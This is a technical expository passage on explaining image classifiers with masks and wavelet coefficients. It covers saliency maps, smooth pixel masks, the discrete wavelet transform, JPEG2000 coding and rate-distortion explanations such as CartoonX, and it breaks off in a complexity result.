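# Wavelet-sparse explanations of image classifiers

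## Saliency maps, masks and the trouble with pixels

A wavelet-sparse explanation is a simplified version of an image that leads an image classifier to the same decision as the original. An algorithm first converts the image into wavelet coefficients, each of which measures how strongly the image varies at one place, scale and orientation. The JPEG2000 format uses the same representation to compress images. The algorithm then searches for a small set of coefficients that preserves the decision. The picture reconstructed from that set tends to show edges and smooth areas. The technique grew out of a difficulty with using pixels to explain the decisions of neural networks.

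An image classifier is a function from pixels to class probabilities. Its input for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is 196,608 numbers, the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. The network computes a score for each class in a fixed list. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, giving positive numbers that add up to 1. Much of the research on explanations uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 2013 benchmark had 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. For one photograph, a classifier might output a probability of 0.717 for "truck", with no indication of which pixels were responsible.

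### Attribution scores

A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of an image mattered to a classifier. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed one from the gradient of the class score, which measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each pixel value. They set each pixel's brightness in the map to the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network.

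These methods give every pixel or region an attribution score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the image itself, so that the scores sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the two. This corrects a flaw in the plain gradient, which is zero once a feature has pushed the output to its maximum, however much the feature contributed. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer. On two common networks, the resulting heat map has only 14 by 14 cells, enough to locate an object but not to show its details.

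Raw gradient maps look like static. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The pixels scattered across the image may really be central to the decision, or the gradient may fluctuate at very small scales for no interesting reason. To support the second explanation, they gradually changed an image by a total amount too small for a person to see. The gradient at a single pixel changed sharply along the way, while the label stayed correct. This shows that the fluctuation is real, but it does not rule out the first explanation, and the same doubt applies to masks.

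Fong and Vedaldi (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. A linear classifier's gradient is the same for every image, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular one. They traced the problem to the kind of change a gradient measures, which is an arbitrary small change to the pixel values. Someone who asks which part of a picture mattered wants to know what would happen if that part were removed.

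### The deletion game and the preservation game

Their alternative was to search for the part directly. A mask $m$ assigns each pixel $u$ a weight between 0 and 1. Weight 1 keeps the pixel, weight 0 replaces it, and values in between mix the two. Fong and Vedaldi tried three replacements: a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. With a constant colour $\mu$, the masked image is

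$$x_m(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu .$$

Write $f_c(x_m)$ for the probability that the classifier gives class $c$ on the masked image. In the deletion game, the aim is to remove as little as possible and still destroy that probability:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \|1-m\|_1 + f_c(x_m).$$

The preservation game turns this round. The aim is to keep as little as possible and still hold the probability up:

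$$\min_m \; \lambda \|m\|_1 - f_c(x_m).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, so the first term is a penalty summed over pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The network stays fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the mask over a few hundred steps.

The preservation and deletion games can give different answers for the same picture. If a photograph shows two dogs, and either would be enough for the label "dog", a preservation mask needs to keep only one of them, while a deletion mask has to remove both. For wavelets, the relevant kind of mask explanation is an answer to the preservation game, meaning a set of weights chosen so that the parts kept are enough for the decision.

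Anyone can check the result of either game by editing the image. In a photograph of a truck, another saliency method had highlighted the rear bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box placed according to their own mask lowered it sharply. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring each in turn confirmed that the spoon contributed more to the prediction. They suspected that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, and a look through some of them seemed to support this.

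### What an unconstrained mask does

For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the mask has 65,536 weights, and neither formula connects a pixel to its neighbours. A hundred scattered pixels incur exactly the same penalty as a solid block of ten by ten. If the scattered pixels give a slightly better score, the mask keeps them and comes out as a scatter of dots. Hege, Kolek and Kutyniok (2022) object in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Wavelets* that people do not usually care about single pixels, and that a set of them can look very jittery.

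A ragged mask may still be a correct account of the classifier, though. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images, that stay confident when 95% of the image is masked and a person can make out nothing in the remainder. The patterns that remain are real regularities of the benchmark, and they are enough on their own for high test accuracy. Even when a scattered mask is correct, it is close to useless to a reader, who cannot tell whether the scatter reflects what the classifier uses or a quirk of the optimisation.

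The second failure is worse because the explanation is wrong about the image. The mask can create an explanation artifact, a pattern that triggers the class but is absent from the original image. For example, if a patch of even grey sky has brightness $b$ and the replacement is black, the masked patch has brightness $b \cdot m(u)$, which is a copy of the mask scaled by $b$. Any pattern in the mask's weights then appears in the sky, including patterns that the classifier associates with some class.

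Fong and Vedaldi found such artifacts in the deletion game. For a photograph of a cup, the optimisation produced a mask with structured swirls along the rim. For a photograph of a pole against the sky, it left the pole alone and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Both masks stopped the classifier from recognising the object, but neither shows why it had recognised the object in the first place. The preservation game can fail in the same way. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph that a classifier had correctly labelled "barn". An unconstrained mask produced an artificial barn from it, drawn in edges that the photograph does not contain. The mask meets the game's criteria, since few pixels survive and the probability of "barn" is high, but the evidence for that label came from the mask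 rather than the photograph.

The mask search produces artifacts because it works much like the usual method for making adversarial examples. An adversarial example, a term that *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced, is an image altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier mislabels it. The usual method holds the network fixed and adjusts the input until the output changes, and the mask search does much the same by adjusting a mask. Replacing the removed pixels with constant colours or noise produced artifacts more easily than blurring them, because those replacements allow sharp contrasts between kept and removed pixels.

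### Smoothness and its price

If the trouble is that neighbouring weights can differ freely, the obvious cure is to forbid it. Fong and Vedaldi did so in two ways at once. They optimised a small mask of 28 by 28 weights and enlarged it eightfold with a blur, so that 784 numbers had to do the work of about 50,000. They also added a total-variation penalty, a charge for differences between neighbouring weights:

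$$\lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta .$$

Here $\nabla m(u)$ holds the differences between the weight at $u$ and those of its neighbours. A hundred isolated pixels of weight 1 have 400 borders with pixels of weight 0, and a block of ten by ten has 40, so the penalty is now ten times larger for the isolated pixels. Fong and Vedaldi set $\beta = 3$, which cubes each difference. A single jump from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the penalty, while ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.01 in total, so the masks look soft, with gradual slopes instead of sharp edges.

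They also shifted the image by a few random pixels relative to the mask during optimisation, so that a mask that depended on exact alignment would stop working. To test the finished masks, they blurred them further, converted them to black and white, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images with all three kinds of replacement. The class probabilities still fell quickly. This is decent evidence that the location of the mask caused the drop, since a finely tuned pattern would be unlikely to survive these changes.

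The objective still had to be tuned. It now added up a class probability, the mask's area and its roughness, which have no common unit, and each choice of weights gave a different mask, with no clear way to compare them. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) avoided these weights by fixing the area in advance, say at 10% of the image, and searching only among masks with a guaranteed smoothness for the one that gives the highest class score. They repeated this for several areas and reported the smallest one at which the score matches that of the full image.

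Both constraints needed some engineering. For the area, they sorted all the weights in the mask and penalised the distance between the sorted list and an ideal list, in which 90% of the entries are 0 and the rest are 1. This also pushes the weights away from the middle. For the smoothness, an ordinary blur would not do, because it flattens peaks and leaves hardly any pixel with full weight. They used a maximum in place of the blur's average:

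$$m(u) = \max_v \; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v),$$

where $\bar m$ is the underlying rough mask and $k$ is a bump of height 1. Every point of weight 1 in $\bar m$ keeps its full weight and spreads a soft disc around itself. Fong and colleagues proved that the resulting mask never changes faster than the bump does. This is the smooth pixel mask, the standard against which the later wavelet methods have to compete.

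The final mask is presented as minimal, meaning that no smaller mask achieves the same score. But the search covers only smooth masks, so the guarantee applies only to those. A smaller ragged mask may well achieve the same score, and the results on CIFAR-10 suggest that such a mask exists for some classifiers.

Requiring smooth masks does prevent artifacts. Kolek and colleagues later counted the edges that appear in an explanation but not in the image, a measure they call the hallucination score, and found almost none with smooth pixel masks. Researchers still use smoothness terms. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) uses a total-variation term to suppress isolated pixels, and *SSplain* (2025) combines sparsity with smoothness to explain how a classifier labels retinal images of premature infants. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*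 (2026) keeps the smoothness term but drops the per-pixel penalty, on the grounds that an optimiser can often satisfy it by dimming the whole image evenly, without selecting anything.

The smoothness guarantee also prevents a mask from isolating thin or intricate evidence. If a mask may change by at most a tenth per pixel, it needs ten pixels to go from fully kept to fully removed. Keeping a harp string two pixels wide therefore also keeps a fading band of about ten pixels on either side, including whatever lies there. Kolek and colleagues give the example of a child playing a harp, where the question is whether the classifier needs the child to recognise the harp. A smooth mask cannot settle this, because the two overlap and the mask takes in parts of both. With a mask on a different representation of the image, they managed to separate the two, and the result suggests that the harp is enough.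 Fong and Vedaldi also noticed that their method failed to highlight very small objects, which they attributed to the penalties on area and roughness.

The smoothness rule protects against artifacts and makes the picture readable, but it sacrifices fine detail everywhere, including where the detail is the evidence. This happens because a pixel mask cannot be sharp along an edge and smooth elsewhere unless someone specifies where the edges are. In a mask on wavelet coefficients, one coefficient can describe a broad, slowly varying area and another a short piece of an edge, so a handful of them already form a picture with some structure. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used this idea to build CartoonX, the first mask method of this kind, in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*. They argued that smooth explanations cannot preserve edges well, and that requiring few wavelet coefficients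 would produce smooth regions with clean borders and leave no smoothness setting to tune.

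## How wavelets describe and compress an image

A photograph has as many wavelet coefficients as pixels, but most of the coefficients are close to zero, and the large ones lie mainly along edges. CartoonX and the JPEG2000 format both rely on this. Both begin with the discrete wavelet transform (DWT), the invertible computation that turns pixels into wavelet coefficients. Its simplest form uses only averages and differences of neighbouring numbers.

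### Averages and differences

Take a row of eight pixels with brightness 8, 8, 8, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, a bright area next to a dark one, and group them into pairs. For a pair $(p, q)$, compute the half-sum and the half-difference:

$$a = \frac{p+q}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{p-q}{2}.$$

The half-sum $a$ is the pair's average, and the half-difference $d$ is each pixel's distance from that average. The step loses no information, because $p = a + d$ and $q = a - d$. The transform stores the differences and repeats the step on the averages until only one average remains.

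| Round | Averages | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8, 8, 8, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | |
| 1 | 8, 5, 2, 2 | 0, 3, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 6.5, 2 | 1.5, 0 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 2.25 |

The output is the last average followed by all the differences: 4.25, 2.25, 1.5, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0. Only four of the eight numbers are non-zero. Each difference has a place and a scale. The 3 comes from comparing the third and fourth pixels, so it is a fine-scale coefficient. The 2.25 comes from comparing the left half of the row with the right half, so it is a coarse-scale coefficient. Running the rounds backwards restores the row. 4.25 ± 2.25 gives 6.5 and 2, 6.5 ± 1.5 gives 8 and 5, and 5 ± 3 gives 8 and 2, the pixels on either side of the jump.

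The saving, four numbers instead of eight in this example, grows quickly with the length of the row. A row of 256 pixels takes eight rounds, since $256 = 2^8$. Each difference compares the left and right halves of one block of pixels, and the blocks within a round do not overlap. If the row is constant except for a single jump, the jump can lie inside at most one block per round. All other blocks are constant, so their differences are zero. That leaves at most eight non-zero differences and one average, or nine numbers for 256 pixels. For such a row of length $n$, where $n$ is a power of 2, the limit is $1 + \log_2 n$ numbers.

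A jump can need even fewer coefficients, depending on its position. The row 8, 8, 8, 8, 2, 2, 2, 2 has only two non-zero coefficients, 5 and 3, because the jump falls between blocks in the first two rounds. Moving an edge by one pixel can therefore change the number of coefficients it needs, even though the picture looks the same.

The better-known Fourier transform writes the row as a sum of waves of different frequencies that each run along the entire row. A Fourier coefficient measures how much of one frequency the row contains, but not where. In the example, all eight Fourier coefficients are non-zero. Changing one pixel alters all eight, but only four of the eight wavelet coefficients. In *Sparse Representations*, the opening chapter of his textbook on wavelets, Mallat (2009) gives the example of an apple in the left corner of an image. Describing it takes many waves, because they must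 add up to an apple in the corner and cancel out everywhere else.

### From a row to an image

For an image, the DWT applies the same step to every column and then to every row. A block of two by two pixels, with $p, q$ in the top row and $r, s$ in the bottom row, turns into four numbers:

$$a = \tfrac{1}{4}(p+q+r+s), \qquad d^1 = \tfrac{1}{4}(p-q+r-s),$$
$$d^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(p+q-r-s), \qquad d^3 = \tfrac{1}{4}(p-q-r+s).$$

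The first coefficient, $a$, is the approximation coefficient, which is the average brightness of the block. The other three are detail coefficients. The horizontal detail $d^1$ compares left with right, so it is large at a vertical edge. A block with 8s on the left and 2s on the right has $a = 5$, $d^1 = 3$ and $d^2 = d^3 = 0$. The vertical detail $d^2$ compares top with bottom, so it is large at a horizontal edge, and the diagonal detail $d^3$ is largest for slanting features. Some authors name the details after the direction of the edge, which swaps "horizontal" and "vertical".

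After one round, a grey image of 256 by 256 pixels has become four arrays of 128 by 128. One of them, the array of averages, is a half-size copy of the image, and the next round works on that copy alone. Five rounds leave an approximation of 8 by 8 numbers and fifteen arrays of details, three for each scale. Kolek and colleagues write the complete output for an image $x$ as

$$\mathrm{DWT}(x) = \{a_{J,n}\}_n \cup \{d^1_{j,n},\, d^2_{j,n},\, d^3_{j,n}\}_{j \le J,\, n},$$

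where $n$ is the position, $j$ is the scale and $J$ is the coarsest scale. The total is still 65,536 numbers. Three quarters of them, 49,152, describe the finest scale, and in a photograph with large smooth areas most of these are tiny. This is where the saving comes from. A colour image goes through the transform three times, once per colour channel.

### Haar, Daubechies and the CDF 9/7 wavelet

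Averaging and differencing neighbours amounts to comparing the signal with a function that Haar constructed in 1910:

$$\psi(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & 0 \le t < 1/2 \\ -1 & 1/2 \le t < 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Multiplying a signal by this function and adding up the result gives the difference between the left and right halves of an interval. Shifted and stretched copies do the same at other places and scales:

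$$\psi_{j,n}(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2^j}}\, \psi\!\left(\frac{t - 2^j n}{2^j}\right).$$

Scaling and shifting the mother wavelet $\psi$ gives copies $\psi_{j,n}$, each of which has width $2^j$ and starts at $2^j n$. A wavelet coefficient is the inner product of the signal with one of these copies. Images need three mother wavelets, one for each kind of detail. Replacing $\psi$ with another suitable function changes only the weights in the sums.

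Haar's wavelet handles constant areas perfectly but gentle slopes badly. For example, all eight Haar coefficients of the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 are non-zero, because neighbouring values always differ. Dropping the small coefficients turns the slope into a staircase, which appears as square blocks in an image. Smoother wavelets took a long time to find. According to Mallat, the mathematician Meyer tried to prove that no smooth wavelet could do what Haar's did, but instead constructed a family of them. The search that followed led to Ingrid Daubechies' wavelets, which are smooth enough to be useful and still cover only a short stretch of the signal.

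A Daubechies wavelet takes weighted sums of four or more neighbouring pixels. The weights in the four-pixel version make the detail coefficient zero wherever pixel values are constant or change linearly, and longer versions extend this to polynomials of higher degree. A wavelet's number of vanishing moments is the number of powers $1, t, t^2, \dots$ on which the detail coefficient is zero. Haar's wavelet has one and the four-pixel Daubechies wavelet has two. More vanishing moments produce more near-zero coefficients in smooth areas, but a longer wavelet also overlaps each edge at more positions, which produces more non-zero coefficients there. *Mathematical Properties of the JPEG2000 Wavelet Filters* (Unser and Blu, 2003) treats filter length as a compromise between these two effects.

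For lossy compression, JPEG2000 uses the CDF 9/7 wavelet. The letters stand for Cohen, Daubechies and Feauveau (1992), who developed this family in *Biorthogonal Bases of Compactly Supported Wavelets*, and the numbers are the lengths of the two filters that compute averages and differences. The wavelet has four vanishing moments, and its filters are symmetric. At the border of the image, where the filters reach beyond the last pixel, this symmetry lets an encoder continue the image as its own mirror image without creating a false edge or storing extra coefficients. *A Tutorial on Modern Lossy Wavelet Image Compression* (Usevitch, 2001) explains that Haar's is the only orthogonal wavelet with short filters that has this symmetry. To be symmetric, the CDF wavelets give up orthogonality and use one set of functions to compute the coefficients and a slightly different set to rebuild the image.

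### Why keeping the largest coefficients works

Suppose that the wavelets $\phi_i$ form an orthonormal basis, meaning that each has length 1, any two are at right angles, and together they can represent every image. Then $f = \sum_i c_i \phi_i$, where $c_i$ is the inner product of the image $f$ with $\phi_i$. Now approximate $f$ with only $N$ of the wavelets, a set $I_N$, and allow any weights $b_i$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error is

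$$\Big\| f - \sum_{i \in I_N} b_i \phi_i \Big\|^2 = \sum_{i \in I_N} (c_i - b_i)^2 + \sum_{i \notin I_N} c_i^2 .$$

Setting $b_i = c_i$ makes the first sum zero. The second sum is smallest when the dropped coefficients are the smallest ones. Keeping the $N$ largest coefficients unchanged is therefore at least as good as any other choice of $N$ wavelets and weights.

The half-sums and half-differences in the worked example do not satisfy the assumption, because the functions behind them do not have length 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2 in every round fixes this. The numbers 4.25, 2.25, 1.5 and 3 then become about 12.0, 6.4, 3.0 and 4.2, and their squares add up to 212, the same as the squares of the eight pixels. The correction matters for any algorithm that compares coefficients across scales, because it changes their ranking. Before the correction, the fine-scale 3 was larger than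 the coarse-scale 2.25. But dropping the 3 only softens the jump, to 8, 8, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, with a squared error of 18, while dropping the 2.25 shifts all eight pixels and gives a squared error of 40.5.

Mallat uses a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels to show how much the choice of coefficients matters. He kept 4,096 coefficients, one sixteenth of the total. When he kept those at the coarsest scales, the squared error was 1.4% of the image's total squared brightness. Keeping the 4,096 largest instead reduced the error to 0.5%, and the picture looked much better because it retained the fine-scale coefficients along the edges. The second version needs extra storage, because the file must also record which coefficients it contains.

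Wavelets have little advantage without this freedom to choose which coefficients to keep. In *Approximations in Bases*, a later chapter of the same textbook, a signal with several jumps has a relative error of about 8.6% when rebuilt from its 128 lowest Fourier frequencies, and practically the same error when rebuilt from 128 coarse-scale wavelet coefficients. The gain comes from using coefficients where the signal changes abruptly. The survey *Emerging applications of geometric multiscale analysis* describes related work by DeVore and others. For functions that ratios of polynomials approximate at a given rate, keeping the largest wavelet coefficients achieves the same rate with far less computation.

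The theorem is about squared error, though, which weights every pixel equally. A large coefficient on the outline of a cloud therefore ranks above a small one in a dog's eye, regardless of which one the classifier uses to recognise the dog.

Keeping the largest coefficients is guaranteed to minimize the squared error only if the basis is orthonormal, and the CDF 9/7 basis is only nearly orthonormal. Usevitch tabulates how strongly an error in the coefficients at each scale affects the squared error of the rebuilt image. For an orthonormal wavelet, every factor is 1. For the 9/7 wavelet, the factors lie between 0.97 and 1.08, so keeping the largest coefficients is close to the best choice. For the shorter 5/3 wavelet, which JPEG2000 uses for lossless compression, they range from 0.67 to 1.44.

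### How JPEG2000 stores the coefficients

Taubman and Marcellin (2002) describe the format in *JPEG2000*. For a colour photograph, an encoder usually starts by converting red, green and blue into one channel for brightness and two for colour. It then applies the DWT to each channel and quantises the coefficients, which means rounding them to a limited set of values. With a step size $\Delta$, a coefficient $c$ becomes the whole number

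$$q = \mathrm{sign}(c) \left\lfloor \frac{|c|}{\Delta} \right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets stand for rounding down. Everything between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ becomes zero, an interval twice as wide as the others. With a step of 2, for instance, 1.5 becomes 0, both 2.25 and 3 become 1, and 4.25 becomes 2. In the smooth parts of a photograph, this turns long stretches of fine-scale coefficients into zeros.

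Next, the encoder divides the coefficients into blocks, typically of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64. It records the most significant binary digit of every coefficient in a block, then the next digit, and so on. A coefficient becomes significant when its first non-zero digit appears, and the encoder waits until then to store its sign. Edges are continuous lines, so large coefficients tend to have large neighbours. The encoder therefore starts each round of digits with the coefficients that are still zero but have a significant neighbour, as these are the most likely to become significant next. Most of the digits are zeros that the encoder can predict from the digits around them, and a correctly predicted zero takes up only a small fraction of a bit.

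Because of this order, cutting off the end of a block's data removes only the least significant digits, which has the same effect as a larger step size, and the image remains usable. According to Unser and Blu, JPEG2000 files are 20 to 50% smaller than ordinary JPEG files of the same visual quality. Ordinary JPEG also divides the image into separate square blocks, whose borders show under strong compression. JPEG2000's wavelets overlap, so its errors spread out more evenly.

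A network can learn to classify images directly from these coefficients. In *Faster and Accurate Classification for JPEG2000 Compressed Images in Networked Applications*, Chamain and Ding (2019) took the 9/7 coefficients from a JPEG2000 decoder before it had rebuilt the image and trained a classifier on them. On CIFAR-10 it reached 91.9% accuracy, against 91.7% for a network trained on pixels. It had 21 convolutional layers instead of 27, but considerably more parameters. When the training data included mirrored copies made by flipping the coefficient arrays, the pictures were distorted and accuracy fell to 89.4%, until Chamain and Ding worked out the correct operation for wavelets. Wavelet-sparse explanations leave the classifier unchanged, and it takes pixels as input, so every candidate set of coefficients has to go through the inverse transform first.

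### Cartoon-like images

To say how well wavelets compress edges in general, mathematicians need a definition of an image with edges. The standard one is the cartoon-like image, an image made of smooth regions separated by smooth edges. In the version given by Kutyniok, Lemvig and Lim (2011), in *Shearlets and Optimally Sparse Approximations*, it is a function on the unit square of the form

$$f = f_0 + f_1 \chi_B .$$

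Here $f_0$ and $f_1$ are twice continuously differentiable, with a fixed bound on their values and derivatives. $B$ is a region inside the square, and $\chi_B$ equals 1 inside it and 0 outside. The border of $B$ is a closed, twice continuously differentiable curve, with a fixed limit on how sharply it bends. $f_0$ can represent a softly shaded background, and $B$ the outline of one object with its own soft shading. An image needs at least two regions to have an edge, and Kutyniok and her co-authors present the model as a compromise between realism and simplicity. An extended version allows the border to have corners.

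The best $N$-term approximation $f_N$ is the closest approximation to $f$ that uses $N$ functions from a given system. For typical cartoon-like images, such as a white disc on a black background, the squared error $\|f - f_N\|^2$ shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$ with Fourier waves and to $N^{-1}$ with wavelets, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many waves but only ten times as many wavelets. Some authors leave the error unsquared, which halves both exponents.

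The wavelet rate follows from counting squares. At the scale where a wavelet covers a square of side $2^{-m}$, the outline of the disc passes through roughly $2^m$ squares. With Haar wavelets, only these squares have non-zero coefficients, since the disc and the background are both constant. A wavelet of length 1 on such a square has height $2^m$, and the square has area $2^{-2m}$, so each coefficient is about $2^{-m}$ in size. Keeping all the non-zero coefficients down to this scale requires

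$$N \approx 1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^m \approx 2 \cdot 2^m$$

of them. The finer scales that remain contribute a squared error of about

$$\sum_{i > m} 2^i \cdot (2^{-i})^2 = \sum_{i > m} 2^{-i} = 2^{-m},$$

which is proportional to $1/N$. Kutyniok and colleagues show that choosing a different wavelet does not improve the rate.

For Fourier waves, the coefficients of the disc fall off with frequency $r$ only as $r^{-3/2}$. Keeping all frequencies up to $R$ takes about $R^2$ coefficients, because frequencies in an image have two dimensions. The squared error left over is about

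$$\int_R^\infty (r^{-3/2})^2 \, r \, dr = \frac{1}{R} \approx N^{-1/2}.$$

The sharp outline therefore requires high frequencies, and since waves have no location, the approximation pays for them over the whole picture.

Wavelets still fall short of the best possible rate, $N^{-2}$. Each wavelet covers a square region, so a long, nearly straight edge needs many of them. Shearlets, which are similar but elongated and tilted, come within a logarithmic factor of the best rate.

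### What the cartoon model leaves out

The main thing cartoon-like images omit is texture, such as fur, grass or gravel, which the smoothness conditions exclude. Mallat (1998) told the International Congress of Mathematicians that no statistical model yet covered the variety of real scenes with edges and textures, and gave this as his reason for working with simpler models. In his textbook, he states that large wavelet coefficients appear near irregular textures as well as edges.

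Wavelets have an advantage over the Fourier transform for isolated edges, but a regular pattern can reverse it. A checkerboard of single pixels with values 8 and 2 is an extreme case. Every block of two by two pixels has an average of 5 and a diagonal detail of 3 or −3, depending on which diagonal is bright. An image of 256 by 256 pixels therefore has 16,384 non-zero diagonal coefficients, a quarter of the total, plus one for the overall average. The Fourier transform represents the same image with two coefficients, one for the average and one for the alternation. Neither transform compresses random noise well, because noise has no structure to use.

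The rates also describe what happens as $N$ grows without limit for a fixed image with a fixed outline. But a photograph has a finite number of pixels, and one of a tree in leaf may contain so many short edges that nearly all of its squares lie along an edge. The $1/N$ rate is little help for such an image, and preserving the trunk against the sky takes far fewer wavelet coefficients than preserving the leaves.

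## Choosing the coefficients that preserve the decision

Image compression keeps the wavelet coefficients that contribute most to how an image looks. A wavelet-sparse explanation needs the ones that hold the classifier's decision in place, and these can be different coefficients. Take a toy image with only four of them, $h = (10, 6, 1, 0.5)$, and a toy classifier whose class probability depends on the third alone:

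$$\Phi(h) = \sigma(8h_3 - 4), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The table shows the effect of keeping some coefficients and setting the rest to zero. It assumes an orthonormal basis, so the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients.

| Coefficients kept | Squared error | Class probability |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 37.25 | 0.018 |
| 10 and 6 | 1.25 | 0.018 |
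| 1 | 136.25 | 0.982 |

If only one coefficient can be kept, compression keeps the 10, which minimizes the squared error but does not preserve the classifier's decision. Keeping only the 1 badly distorts the image but leaves the probability unchanged. Compression would keep the 1 only if it could keep at least three coefficients.

Kolek and colleagues present CartoonX as a counterpart to wavelet compression. Both methods transform the image, keep a limited number of coefficients and transform back. Compression replaces the dropped coefficients with zeros and measures the error between the two images, while CartoonX replaces them with random noise and measures the change in the classifier's output. The compression problem is much easier, since in an orthonormal basis keeping the largest coefficients solves it. That does not work for a neural network, because the effect of dropping one coefficient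 depends on which others are present.

### From pixels to any representation

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that studies how short a description can be for a given error. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, applied it to classifiers. Let $S$ be a set of pixels to keep. Draw a random image $n$ from a perturbation distribution $\mathcal{V}$, and build an altered image $y$ that equals the original $x$ on $S$ and equals $n$ everywhere else. The expected distortion of $S$ is

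$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\big)^2\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the classifier's score for the class and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random draws. The rate-distortion function

$$R(\epsilon) = \min\{\,|S| : D(S) \le \epsilon\,\}$$

gives the smallest number of pixels that keeps the distortion within $\epsilon$. A set of that size is a rate-distortion explanation (RDE).

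This is close to Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, but the preservation game rewards any rise in the class probability, even above its original value, while RDE penalises changes in both directions. The expected distortion in RDE is half the squared shift of the average score plus half the variance of the score, so a set that gives the right score on average still has high distortion if the score varies widely between draws of noise.

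Macdonald and colleagues used Gaussian noise fitted to the training images. To avoid drawing thousands of samples, they computed how the mean and variance of the noise change from layer to layer of the network, treating the values in each layer as Gaussian. For a handwritten six, their method marked an area at the top of the digit that distinguishes it from a zero or an eight.

Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, extended RDE from pixels to audio, explaining a classifier that recognises instruments from a single recorded note. They represented each sound wave as a list of frequencies, each with a magnitude (how strong the frequency is) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). This let them test whether magnitude or phase matters more, which they could not do with a mask on the raw sound wave. A second network, trained to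 fill gaps plausibly, supplied the replacement values. For each instrument family, they optimised one weight for all magnitudes and one for all phases over every sample. The phase weight was at or near 1 for eight of the ten families. Strings were the clearest exception, with a magnitude weight of 1.0 and a phase weight of 0.0.

The general version comes from Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*. They write the input as $x = f(h_1, \dots, h_k)$, where the $h_i$ are its parts in some representation and $f$ turns the parts back into an input. A mask $s$ gives each part a weight $s_i$, and random values $v$ from the perturbation distribution fill in for whatever the mask removes. The altered input is

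$$y = f\big(s \odot h + (1-s) \odot v\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The best mask with at most $\ell$ parts solves

$$\min_{s \in \{0,1\}^k} \; \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[d\big(\Phi(x), \Phi(y)\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|s\|_0 \le \ell .$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two outputs of the classifier, and $\|s\|_0$ counts the non-zero weights. In Pixel RDE, the parts are pixels and $f$ changes nothing. In CartoonX, the parts are wavelet coefficients and $f$ is the inverse DWT.

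### Why the representation matters

The choice of $f$ can determine whether a short explanation exists. Suppose a classifier takes a point in the plane and outputs 1 if it lies in the upper right quarter and 0 otherwise. The point to explain lies at 45 degrees, halfway between the centre and the edge of a disc of radius 1. The mask may keep only one coordinate.

In ordinary coordinates, keeping either the horizontal or the vertical position and drawing the other at random from $-1$ to $1$ moves the point out of the quarter half the time. Polar coordinates describe the point by its angle and its distance from the centre. If the mask keeps the angle, the output stays at 1 for every random distance, so the angle alone explains the decision completely. Keeping the distance and drawing the angle at random changes the output three times out of four.

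Kolek and colleagues make the argument with a similar picture of an imaginary classifier. Their caption names the angle as the relevant coordinate, while the mask in their text keeps the distance, but the argument works either way. They also use the picture to explain why gradients at the original point are not enough. The output can be nearly flat around that point in one direction but change sharply further out, and only replacement values that go far enough reveal the change.

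The case for using wavelets with photographs is that a few coefficients already form a picture people can read. This helps the reader, but there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on pixels to make its decisions in terms of wavelets. RDE would return a mask whether or not it did.

### How hard the exact problem is

No efficient method for finding the smallest sufficient set is likely to exist. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, proved a precise result for a simplified setting. The input is a string of $d$ bits, the classifier is a Boolean function made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, and the replacement values are fair coin flips. A set $S$ is $\delta$-relevant if fixing its bits at their original values preserves the output with probability at least $\delta$:

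$$P\big(\Phi(y) = \Phi(x) \,\big|\, y_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta .$$

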